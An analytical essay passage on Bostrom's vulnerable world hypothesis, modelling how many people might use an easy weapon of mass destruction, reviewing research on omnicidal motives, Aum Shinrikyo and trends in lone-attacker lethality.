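The empirical claims are about how many people belong to the residual, how many of them could get the weapon, how many would succeed, and whether for any real technology these numbers together would amount to devastation. A critic who thinks that hardly anybody would ever use an easy nuclear bomb disagrees with Bostrom about one of these numbers. If the critic is right, easy nukes is not a Type-1 vulnerability, and the definition still stands, though nothing meets it. For the same reason, anyone who claims that a real technology is dangerous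 has to show that the numbers are large enough, and can't establish this by calling it a Type-1 vulnerability.

### When it takes many attacks

Two short calculations show which numbers matter. The first is for a weapon like an easy nuclear bomb, where devastation takes many separate attacks.

Let *r* be the fraction of people who attempt an attack, *s* the fraction of attempts that succeed, and *k* the number of people each success kills. In a population of *N*, the number of deaths is *N* × *r* × *s* × *k*. Dividing by *N* gives the share of the population killed:

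share killed = *r* × *s* × *k*

If one person in a million tries to kill a million people, *r* × *k* is 1, and the share of the population killed is *s*. So the attackers reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent when 15 per cent of them succeed, whatever the size of the population. In a world of eight billion there are 8,000 attempts, and 1,200 successes kill 1.2 billion people. In a world of 80 million there are 80 attempts, and 12 successes kill 12 million people, which is also 15 per cent.

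The result assumes that there are always another million people within reach of the next bomb. In 2018 the United Nations counted 548 cities with at least a million inhabitants, and about 1.7 billion people lived in them. To kill 1.2 billion people in those cities, the attackers would have to kill about 70 per cent of the inhabitants.

If these cities were split into 1,700 districts of a million people each, and every successful attack destroyed one district, 1,200 successful attackers would reach the threshold if each chose a different district. But the people in Bostrom's story don't coordinate, so some would bomb districts that others had already destroyed. If they chose at random, it would take about 2,080 successful attacks to destroy 1,200 different districts, which raises the necessary success rate from 15 per cent to 26 per cent.

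Real attackers' targets would overlap more than this, because many would choose a famous capital or the city they live in. People would also flee after the first few explosions, and a bomb in a small town would kill far fewer than a million. But a large thermonuclear bomb might destroy an entire metropolitan area. These 548 cities average about 3.1 million inhabitants. If they were all that size and each bomb killed everyone in one city, destroying about 390 cities would be enough. Attackers who chose at random would need about 670 successes to hit that many, or 8 per cent of the 8,000 attempts.

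The attackers might also reach Bostrom's economic threshold first, because destroying a few hundred of the world's largest cities could plausibly cut world GDP by more than half for over a decade while killing far fewer than 1.2 billion people.

So the shortage of large cities would not prevent civilization's devastation if Bostrom's estimate is roughly right, but it does make the outcome depend more on that estimate. If only one person in ten million made an attempt, there would be 800 attempts. Even if each killed a million people, the death toll would be 800 million, which is below the threshold.

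### When one attack is enough

The other calculation is for a weapon that can devastate civilization in a single use, such as the biological agent in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom". Here it doesn't matter how many people try, only whether anybody does. If each of *n* empowered actors has an independent chance *p* of using the weapon successfully, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one use is therefore

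1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the formula behind the unilateralist's curse, with attackers in place of people who leak a secret. With *p* at one in a million, it gives these results:

| Empowered actors | Expected number who use the weapon | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99% |

The risk from a weapon like this depends on the absolute number of people who can use it, regardless of the size of the rest of the population. A thousand specialists with the power to end civilization would be worrying, but probably none of them would use it, whereas at least one person in a group of five million almost certainly would. Most of the increase in risk happens between a hundred thousand and a few million people. A technology might therefore spread for years with little risk and then become extremely dangerous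 after another tenfold increase in users.

The formula assumes that everyone who tries succeeds. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, *p* falls to one in ten million, and it takes ten times as many empowered actors to reach the same risk.

The calculation is more complicated for weapons that need a team, such as Bostrom's bio-doom weapon, which would take five people working for a year to make. A leader would recruit people who already agreed with him, or would deceive the others about the purpose of the work. The chance that all five belonged to the residual would be one in 10^30 only if they were put together at random and each had a one-in-a-million chance of belonging. For these weapons, *n* should therefore stand for the number of capable groups and *p* for the chance that a group uses the weapon. Bostrom's one-in-a-million estimate is for individuals, so it doesn't give *p* for groups.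 He expects bio-doom to destroy civilization within a few years, but this depends on how easily destructive people find one another, which his estimate doesn't include.

### How long a civilization would last

Neither calculation includes time. The physician John Sotos added it in a model of how long a technical civilization survives once many people have the power to end it. He was thinking mainly of biotechnology. In his model, *E* is the number of people or groups able to end the civilization, and *P* is each one's chance of doing so in a given year.

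The chance that one actor does not end civilization this year is 1 − *P*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *P*)^*E*. If nothing changes from year to year, the chance that the civilization is still there after *y* years is

*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting *C*(*y*) to one half gives the median lifetime, by which half of all such civilizations would have ended. This is about 0.7/(*EP*) when *P* is small. The average lifetime is a little longer, about 1/(*EP*), because a few lucky civilizations last a very long time.

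To estimate *E*, Sotos used PubMed, the American government's database of biomedical research, and arrived at 179,765 authors of papers on genetic techniques. There is no comparable source for *P*, so the natural thing to do is try several values:

| Annual chance per actor (*P*) | Median lifetime | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 4 years | about 1 in 64 million |
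| 1 in 10 million | about 39 years | 17% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 390 years | 84% |
| 1 in a billion | about 3,900 years | 98% |

Sotos concludes that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about *P*. The middle rows of the table fall in this range. But the lifetime is inversely proportional to *P*, and nobody knows *P* to within a factor of a hundred. If *P* is one in a billion, the same model gives a median lifetime of nearly four thousand years.

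Bostrom's one in a million can't go straight into this formula, because it is a share of people and *P* is a chance per year. Suppose that one specialist in a million belongs to the residual, that each such person acts at some point in a forty-year career, and that new specialists replace the old ones. Then the annual chance per specialist is one in 40 million, and the median lifetime is about 154 years. That is still alarmingly short, but about forty times longer than the four years in the top row.

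The estimate of *E* is also doubtful. Publishing a paper on genetic techniques does not make a person able to end civilization, and there may be no method that any of these authors could use to do it. In that case *E* is zero and the model gives no risk. The figure of 179,765 is better read as a guess at how many people could use such a method if somebody discovered one and it required professional skill. Many more people could use a method that required less skill.

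Sotos also offered his model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many planets. Each median lifetime halves the number of surviving civilizations, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one in 10^24 would be left. With a median of 39 years, this takes about 3,100 years. If every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it can settle other star systems, almost none would last long enough to be seen.

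The mathematician Joshua Cooper had already proposed much the same explanation in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argues that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry. It will then destroy itself when some individual designs an "omnicidal" pathogen, one that kills everyone. He also discusses how humans might protect themselves, particularly in the short term.

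Cooper's claim is much bolder than Bostrom's. To explain why we see no alien civilizations, Cooper needs self-destruction to be nearly universal, because a single exception could spread through the galaxy. Every intelligent species must therefore have its own apocalyptic residual, including species whose psychology is nothing like that of humans, and a pathogen able to kill everyone must always be possible and easier to make than a defense against it. Bostrom's claim is only about humans, it leaves open whether the technology exists, and its threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the population. Doubts about Cooper's answer to the Fermi paradox therefore do not carry over to easy nukes.

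### If the danger changes over time

Sotos's formula keeps *E* and *P* constant. If they never changed, every civilization would eventually end, however small the annual risk. But the number of people with a skill usually grows, and defenses can improve.

When *P* is one in ten million, the median lifetime is 39 years. If the number of capable people doubles every ten years, the median falls to about 19 years. If instead the annual risk starts at the same level but halves every twenty years, perhaps because vaccines and policing improve, the total risk over all future time is limited, and the civilization has about a 60 per cent chance of never destroying itself in this way. For an actual civilization, the direction of the trend may matter more than the risk in any one year.

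Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, applies similar mathematics to nuclear war and rejects a constant risk for this reason. He multiplies the rate of nuclear close calls by the chance that a close call turns into a nuclear exchange. Seven of the eight close calls he lists happened during the Cold War (1950 to 1991), so he estimates separate risks for the Cold War and the years since. Under high-alert nuclear postures, he finds an annual risk between 0.1 and 2 per cent. If the risk stayed constant, the median time to a nuclear exchange would be about 690 years at the lower rate and 35 years at the higher.

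Alfano acknowledges that little of this comes from data. The frequency of close calls comes from the historical record, but there is no nuclear exchange on record, so he has to assume the chance that a close call escalates. Seven close calls in 41 years is about one every six years. If one close call in a hundred leads to war, the annual risk is about 0.17 per cent. If one in ten does, it is about 1.7 per cent. Alfano describes his estimates as direct transformations of the probabilities he assumed.

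The same criticism applies more strongly to Sotos, because Alfano has eight incidents to count and there is no list of occasions when a biologist nearly ended civilization. The formula is useful for working out what follows from a given *P*, but the lifetimes in the table are not forecasts.

### Differences between people and uncertainty about everyone

Sotos gives every actor the same *P* and treats its value as known. In reality, *P* differs from person to person, and nobody knows its value. These two problems are easy to confuse, but correcting them changes the answer in opposite directions.

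For a given average chance of ending civilization, differences between people always lower the probability that civilization survives. Suppose a million people could end civilization this year, and their average chance of doing so is one in a million. If they all have exactly that chance, civilization survives the year with a probability of 37 per cent. If one of them is certain to do it and the other 999,999 never would, the average is the same, but civilization is certain to end.

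The effect is usually tiny, though. With Sotos's 179,765 authors and an average *P* of one in ten million, the chance of surviving a century is 17 per cent. If half the authors are harmless and the other half each have a *P* of two in ten million, the chance is the same to several decimal places. Differences between people matter when a few are vastly more dangerous than the rest.

Now suppose that all the authors share one of the same two values. Either none of them would ever end civilization, or each has a two in ten million chance of doing so per year, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The average *P* is still one in ten million, but the chance of surviving a century is about 51 per cent, three times as high as before.

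This is because the dangerous half certainly exists in the first version. In the second, there is an even chance of no danger, in which case civilization is sure to survive. If the danger is real, civilization survives with a probability of only 2.7 per cent. Its overall chance of survival is the average of 100 and 2.7, or about 51 per cent. Uncertainty about a shared *P* always raises expected survival compared with a calculation that uses the average value, so putting a single best guess for *P* into Sotos's formula gives a result that is too pessimistic.

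Anders Sandberg describes a similar effect in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which estimates the number of civilizations in the Milky Way. When researchers used their full uncertainty about each factor instead of just a best guess, the average came out at 27 million. But the median was about one, and there was a 53 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. A few very high possibilities pulled up the average. Similarly, an average *P* can be high even when there is a good chance of no danger.

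A person who learns that there is a 51 per cent chance of surviving the century, and that almost all of it comes from the chance that the threat was never real, still has good reason to find out whether the threat is real and to prepare in case it is.

Survival over time provides some of that information. If civilization survives the first twenty years after the weapon becomes available, the chance that *P* is zero rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because survival is more likely if there is no danger. This evidence needs some care, since nobody would be left to do the calculation if civilization had destroyed itself. Alfano mentions this as a reason why past experience tends to understate the risk of the worst catastrophes. The problem is less serious for devastation as Bostrom defines it, because 85 per cent of the population could survive it and would know that it had happened.

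### If attackers respond to the same events

Bostrom's appeal to the law of large numbers works only if people make up their minds more or less independently. But people who might commit mass murder watch the same news and join the same movements. A war, a new ideology or one spectacular attack could affect thousands of them at once.

When devastation requires many attacks, this makes the outcome much less predictable. Suppose it takes 400 successful bombings and the expected number is 800. If the bombers act independently, they are virtually certain to reach 400. But suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance of some event triggering 8,000 successful bombings, and that otherwise there are none. The expected number is still 800, but the chance of devastation is only 10 per cent.

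The effect reverses if the expected number is below the threshold. If 200 bombings are expected and the bombers act independently, 400 would practically never happen. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance of 2,000 bombings and otherwise none, the expected number is still 200, but the chance of devastation is again 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the apocalyptic residual is too small to be dangerous can therefore be badly wrong if its members tend to act together.

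The hypothesis is that devastation is "extremely likely", which a large expected number of attacks is not enough to establish. There would also have to be hundreds of attackers even in quiet years, when no war or movement is stirring people up. Bostrom's claim that people have many unrelated motives makes this more plausible, because a jealous extortionist and a religious fanatic are unlikely to lose interest at the same time.

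## Whether enough people would want mass destruction

Bostrom lists the motives for destroying a city in one sentence and does not say how common any of them is. The philosopher Émile Torres had criticized this kind of omission three years earlier, in *Agential Risks* (2016). Torres wrote that researchers described dangerous technologies at length but said little about the people who might use them beyond mentioning "psychopaths" or "terrorists". A follow-up article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everybody can get many kinds of world-destroying weapons, but they are all peaceful. In the other, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can get it, but they are all psychopaths. Counting only the weapons would make the second world look safer, although it is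 more dangerous.

### Who would press the button

Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. If the button kills everyone, the person must be willing to die and must want everyone else dead. Most terrorists don't meet both conditions. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not have done by killing everyone. A suicide bomber normally dies for a group that he expects to survive, and North Korea's rulers want to stay in power.

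That leaves Torres with superintelligent machines and four kinds of people. These include apocalyptic terrorists, who believe they must destroy the world to save it, and radical environmentalists, some of whom think the rest of nature would be better off without humans. Others, like Kaczynski, want industrial civilization to collapse but do not want humanity to die out.

Negative utilitarians hold that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this seems to require killing everyone, since the dead don't suffer. In a forum comment, Simon Knutsson welcomes the suggestion that classical utilitarianism, which also counts happiness, may face a similar objection. But an awkward implication of a moral theory is very weak evidence about what its supporters would do.

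The fourth kind are people who simply want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Torres suspects this is the largest group. Torres gives the example of Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, and thinks they would have pressed the button. Their propane bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but failed to explode.

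Torres is guessing what two dead teenagers would have done with an imaginary device. They hated their schoolmates, and Torres has to suppose that they might have come to hate the whole world in the same way. But they would not have needed to hate the whole world to use a bomb that destroys one city.

Torres found no notable group that combined a wish to die with a wish to kill everyone. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft behind a comet, but they did not try to kill anyone else. In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres separates people's motives from their aims. The aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off a global war, or cause extinction, and only extinction requires everyone to die.

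### Individuals and groups

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) approach the question from terrorism studies but begin much as Bostrom does. They think it almost certain that, among roughly eight billion people, at least a handful would decide to exterminate humanity because of despair, a delusion that commands it, or a belief system that makes sense only to them. Bostrom's estimate implies far more people, 8,000, but it includes anyone who would destroy a city.

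They then offer some comfort, because at present an individual has much less chance than a group of doing harm on this scale, and nearly all of a group's members would have to want it. People join violent movements out of family loyalty, for love or for excitement, but few would go along with the end of the world for these reasons. The group would need a shared ideology that calls for it, and such ideologies are far rarer than private obsessions.

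Kallenborn and Ackerman find three ideologies that could plausibly motivate someone to wipe out humankind, which overlap with Torres's list. "Cathartic utopians" want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Most are harmless because they are content to wait for God or some other outside force to destroy it. Extreme environmentalists put the biosphere before humanity. The third ideology is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it. In a shorter version of their article, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, they describe the motive to wipe out humankind as "by no means common among terrorists".

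They also examine how terrorists might succeed. Engineered microbes are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make themselves and that might threaten humanity in a direct attack. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons, though they might trick nuclear states into a war. Terrorists might also sabotage a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Or an attack with smaller aims might distract governments from other dangers, or provoke them into a disastrous overreaction. The indirect routes can take much less skill than a direct attack, which requires an extraordinary amount, but they lead to catastrophe only if some other danger, such as an approaching asteroid, is there to cause it.

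Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", though new technology could raise it. By existential harm they mean human extinction or the collapse of global civilization, and they say that a single nuclear bomb in New York would not qualify. They accept that some terrorists have the motive, so their conclusion rests mostly on capability. Their strongest reason for reassurance about nuclear terrorism is that terrorists could never get enough bombs, and easy nukes would remove that obstacle. Their conclusion about the real world is therefore compatible with Bostrom's conclusion about his imaginary one.

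### The skeptics' case

Most terrorists have political goals and need supporters who will be alive to benefit if they succeed. A movement that destroyed a foreign capital would horrify many of the people it claimed to represent and would bring overwhelming retaliation. Its leaders therefore have good reason to restrain, expel or betray a recruit who wants to go that far. Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about shared motives strengthens this argument, because one frightened member can end a conspiracy.

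People who talk about destroying humanity also seem to rarely act on it. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare other species. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if doing so would kill millions of people. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote both but mention no attack by either. According to Torres, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which thinks the Earth would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion.

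The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that governments and the press inflate the danger of terrorism. In Cato Unbound's *Terror Theology*, written five years after the September 11 attacks, he pointed out that Muslim extremists had killed fewer people outside war zones since 2001 than the number of Americans who had drowned in bathtubs. The FBI had searched for years without finding a true terrorist cell in the United States, which one of Mueller's opponents took as proof that the FBI was incompetent. Mueller complained that the existence of terrorists had become "an unfalsifiable proposition".

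The bathtub comparison is a weak objection to the easy-nukes thought experiment, because the number of people terrorists kill depends on their weapons as well as their wishes. The complaint about unfalsifiability is more serious, because anyone who believes in a large apocalyptic residual should be able to say what evidence would count against it.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar demand of people who warn about engineered pandemics. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he quotes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues whose list of "myths" about synthetic biology includes the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. In *Epistemics* (2023), he observes that writers looking for a group that wanted to kill everyone always seem to choose the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. If such groups were at all common, these writers would presumably have other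 examples.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo was active from 1984 to 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas and taught that a third world war was coming. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, Asahara came to believe that the cult had to start this war and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After its candidates failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

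Aum Shinrikyo had much better resources than most terrorist groups. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Thorstad quotes, writes that it attracted several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. The cult tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and failed. It had more success with nerve agents, and on 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Ord puts the death toll from all of the cult's chemical attacks at 22.

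Aum was a large organization with trained scientists that set out to start the apocalypse, yet its most famous attack killed about as many people as the two teenagers at Columbine did. This is reassuring about weapons that are hard to make, but much less so about Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", which would take five semi-skilled people a year. Aum could easily have supplied them. It used the deadliest weapons it managed to produce, so Bostrom's claim that it would likely have used something worse seems right.

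Thorstad shows that some writers are wrong to say the cult wanted human extinction. Ord writes that it sought "the destruction of humanity", and the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie write that it wanted biological weapons to cause extinction. But in the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's book on the cult, Asahara expects to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers, who will then rebuild Japan and eventually the world. The cult's doctors planned to preserve enough medical knowledge and supplies to start again.

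Thorstad's correction is important for estimating extinction risk, but it barely affects Bostrom's argument, because killing everyone outside one's own group would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Thorstad remarks in passing that the world is "replete with groups that want to kill most of humanity", and that only the wish to kill everyone is extremely rare. He gives no evidence for the first claim, which is probably an exaggeration. If it were true, Bostrom would need no further evidence of motive.

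Thorstad also argues that it is much harder to design a pandemic that spares one group than one that kills indiscriminately, because other people could use the same bunkers, islands or vaccines. This gives a sensible group a good reason to hold back, but a group that wrongly believes it is safe may still release a weapon that will kill its own members too. Aum, for example, taught that people with "great karma" would survive.

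One case isn't enough to work out how often groups like Aum arise. If they appear at random and there has been one in the last sixty years, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from one every 11 years to one every 2,400 years. RISE, a small Chicago group of the 1970s, might be a second case, since it wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Two cases would narrow the range only to between one every 8 years and one every 250 years. Aum is also famous because it attacked, so nobody can tell from its case how many groups had similar beliefs but never attacked.

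Bostrom's other example is al-Qaeda. Its September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, and it plausibly would have destroyed a city if it could. But as Torres says, al-Qaeda wants to change humanity rather than destroy it, and a plague that killed billions would kill many of the Muslims it hopes to rule. It therefore belongs to the apocalyptic residual if the easily made weapon is a nuclear bomb, but probably not if it is an uncontrollable pathogen.

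### How much the dispute matters

Torres suggests matching each type of person with the weapons they would want. A negative utilitarian, for example, would not want a weapon that leaves many people alive and suffering, while an enemy of industrial society might choose a nuclear bomb or a pathogen that leaves some people alive. This table extends the idea to the weapons in Bostrom's argument. It assumes that each person is willing to kill, although most people with these beliefs are not.

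| Type of person | Bomb that destroys a city | Pathogen that kills billions | Pathogen that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political terrorists | A few might use it | Very unlikely | No |
| Apocalyptic believers who expect to survive | Yes | Yes | Only by misjudging it |
| Enemies of industrial civilization | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who want humanity extinct for nature's sake | Little reason to | Perhaps | Yes |
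| Negative utilitarians | No | No | Yes |
| People who want to kill as many as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The skeptics' best evidence is about the right-hand column, where hardly any group has ever belonged. The easy-nukes scenario requires hundreds of people who fit the first column or are extortionists. Bostrom lists extortionists, but the table omits them.

How well groups restrain their members also depends on the weapon. If building a bomb takes an organization, moderate leaders can stop a member who wants to use it, but a member who could build one in his kitchen wouldn't need their permission. Group restraint is therefore a strong reason to doubt that terrorists will use nuclear weapons in the real world, but a weak reason to doubt that someone would use easy nukes. It matters more for bio-doom, because that takes a team.

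With bio-doom, though, a single willing team is enough, and someone could also release the pathogen by mistake. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button. The chance that at least one of them presses it within ten years is over 99 per cent. If enough people had access and were careless, civilization could end even if the apocalyptic residual were empty, though this would not be the Type-1 vulnerability that Bostrom defines.

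Bostrom doubts that the exact size of the residual matters much. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon might be. He thinks a weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people is about as likely to kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

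His figure is easy to reproduce. Eight billion is 8,000 times one million, or about 3.9 orders of magnitude larger. If the residual is just large enough for the weakest of these weapons to devastate civilization, halving it means that each attacker must kill twice as many people to have the same effect. A doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the halving saves civilization from about 0.3/3.9, or 8 per cent, of the possible weapons.

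By the same method, a residual a hundred times smaller would save civilization from about half of them. Bostrom's figure of one in a million could therefore be twice too high without changing the result much, but an error of a hundredfold would matter a great deal. This assumes, as Bostrom does, that each level of destructiveness is about equally likely, which is only a way of expressing ignorance. If easily made weapons usually turn out to be closer in destructiveness to a bomb than to a plague, the number of attackers matters far more than he suggests.

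### What the record of attacks can reveal

The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group was the 2001 anthrax attack, which killed five people, according to *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (Kaufman, 2023). Such attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to kill people this way, or because hardly anyone can. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about the reasons, and learned that biological weapons are difficult to make.

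When very few people can make a weapon, a lack of attacks is almost no evidence about how many people want to use it. Suppose that 8,000 people in the world would release a deadly pathogen, but only one person in 100,000 is able to make it. If skill and motive are unrelated, there is a 92 per cent chance that nobody has both. If only 80 people would release it, the chance is 99.9 per cent. In both cases, the world would most likely see no attacks.

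Kaufman gives another reason why the record may mislead. People who want humanity to die out, for the sake of animals or to end suffering, may regard a small attack as pointless cruelty. They would do nothing until they had a real chance of killing everyone, so they would not appear in any list of past attackers. Knutsson similarly points out that lists of people who have expressed a wish to kill everyone leave out those who keep that wish to themselves.

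Kaufman may well be right, but his argument could explain any number of peaceful years, which was Mueller's complaint. It also applies only to people for whom a small attack is worthless. Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible can already use a gun, a truck or a fire instead of waiting for a pathogen, and very few people do. This is evidence that the first column of the table is smaller than it might be, though some people who would never shoot a stranger might be willing to leave a bomb and walk away.

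Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the number of attackers who clearly tried to kill as many people as their weapons allowed with the number of people who had access to the same weapons. Airline pilots would be a useful group because nearly all of them could kill a planeload of passengers, and deliberate crashes are hard to hide. Police files on foiled plots might show how many plotters wanted far worse weapons than they could get, as Aum did. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may be unlike the one that succeeds, so these files would be more useful for estimating how common the motive is than for predicting who will succeed.

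Counts of suspects need particular care because suspects may not want mass destruction. In November 2026 the FBI told Congress that it had more than 1,474 open cases of "nihilistic violent extremism", up about 85 per cent that year, as the news agency IANS reported in *US* (2026). The FBI uses the term for people driven by hostility to society and a desire to destabilize it through chaos and destruction. The total is roughly four cases per million Americans, which is higher than Bostrom's one in a million, but these are investigations, many of them into online networks that blackmail and abuse children. The FBI says that some members of these networks want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. Nobody knows how many of the rest would destroy a city.

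## Whether an easy weapon of mass destruction is there to be found

The argument from the apocalyptic residual assumes that the weapon exists. It supports the conditional claim that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of household materials, civilization would probably not last. Almost everyone can accept this, including many people who think Bostrom's estimate of the residual is too high. But it is a warning about the real world only if research is likely to discover a weapon of this kind, and the thought experiment provides no evidence that it is.

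The chance that an easy weapon devastates civilization is the chance that somebody discovers one, multiplied by the chance that the discovery leads to devastation. Suppose two people agree that a discovery would have a 95 per cent chance of leading to devastation, but one puts the chance of discovery at 1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. Their estimates of the overall danger are then about 1 per cent and 48 per cent. They could agree about the easy-nukes story and still disagree this much about the real world. Bostrom gives no figure for the chance of discovery.

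### The missing trend

If technology were gradually putting the means of mass destruction into private hands, small groups should have become more destructive over time. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that they had. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that many people in the technology industry thought small groups could do increasing damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these methods. His post was a response to this view in the industry more than to Bostrom, who does not claim that the world is in fact vulnerable.

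Hanson added a comment by Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the military historian Trevor Dupuy's index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index estimates how many people a weapon could kill in an hour under ideal conditions, and it rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is true, but governments can guard a limited number of warheads, and so far they seem to have done so.

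In 2012, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had gone further. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, he proposed as a "theorem" that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him that one attacker could kill several hundred people, whether with old methods such as fire and poison or new ones such as drones. Nobody on Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers had killed more than 100. Teams did not kill many more people per member. The nineteen September 11 hijackers killed about 150 people each, and fewer if their leaders and supporters are counted. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people to make bombs that killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three deaths per worker.

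Kelly's explanation is that killing many people at once is complicated and takes helpers, any of whom might refuse. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a similar restraint in terrorist groups. But the Manhattan Project figure depends on who counts as a participant. The plane that bombed Hiroshima had a crew of twelve, so if 100,000 people died there, that is more than 8,000 deaths per crew member. The other workers had to invent the bomb and produce the material for it, but people who use a technology rarely have to invent it too. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing 149 other people. He relied on the work of thousands of engineers but didn't need any of them to agree to the crash.

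Newer evidence goes partly against the sceptics. In *Why have public mass shootings become more deadly?*, Lankford and Silver (2020) documented that public mass shootings in the United States have become substantially deadlier since 1966. They found that about half of the 35 shootings with the most casualties up to August 2019, each with at least sixteen people killed or wounded, had happened since the start of 2010. That is about 1.8 a year, compared with 0.4 a year before 2010, an increase far larger than population growth can explain.

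This is the kind of series Hanson had not seen, so his claim no longer holds for guns in at least one country. Technology is only part of the reason. The deadliest attackers often plan for a long time and want fame, and Lankford and Silver think attackers have also become more likely to acquire powerful weapons.

The maximum death toll has hardly changed. The worst of these shootings killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, and none of the many later ones killed more, according to The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life*. Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb and 69 by shooting in Norway in 2011, according to CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*. An arsonist killed 192 people in the subway of Daegu, South Korea, in 2003. Kelly was wrong if he meant that no lone attacker ever kills more than 100 people, but his limit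 of several hundred still holds.

An easy nuclear bomb might let one person kill a million. If the record for a lone attacker stood at 200 deaths and doubled every twenty years, it would take about 250 years to reach that number. The data are therefore fairly reassuring about a gradual slide towards easy nukes, but much less so about the sudden discovery Bostrom describes. The largest bombs of 1944 had the explosive power of several tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had that of about 15,000 tons. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extending a graph of earlier explosives. Kelly concedes that people could invent a weapon that lets one person kill thousands, though he expects social pressure to prevent it. His theorem therefore describes what has happened so far and is not a law of nature.

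### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen is more worried about sudden discoveries. He uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways of ending humanity, or at least of doing catastrophic damage to the world. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) sets a higher bar of human extinction or the death of more than 90 per cent of people. Easy nukes might well fall short of this but still meet Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Nielsen says nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, but he argues that people are bad at judging in advance whether one exists.

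He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never work. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but nothing in his experience of explosives suggested that a few pieces of inert metal could destroy a city. Understanding why they could required physics that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades earlier.

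Nielsen was also surprised by how little energy a nuclear explosion takes. One kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules, or 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $58,000. Actual bombs cost even less per kiloton. The American B83 has a yield of up to 1.2 megatons and cost an estimated $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing. That is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars.

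So the expense of a nuclear weapon comes from producing the nuclear material and turning it into a weapon, not from the energy it releases. Nielsen argues that ignorance may be part of why these steps are expensive. The figures remove one reason for thinking an easier method is impossible, but many other reasons could remain, and the figures don't show that such a method exists.

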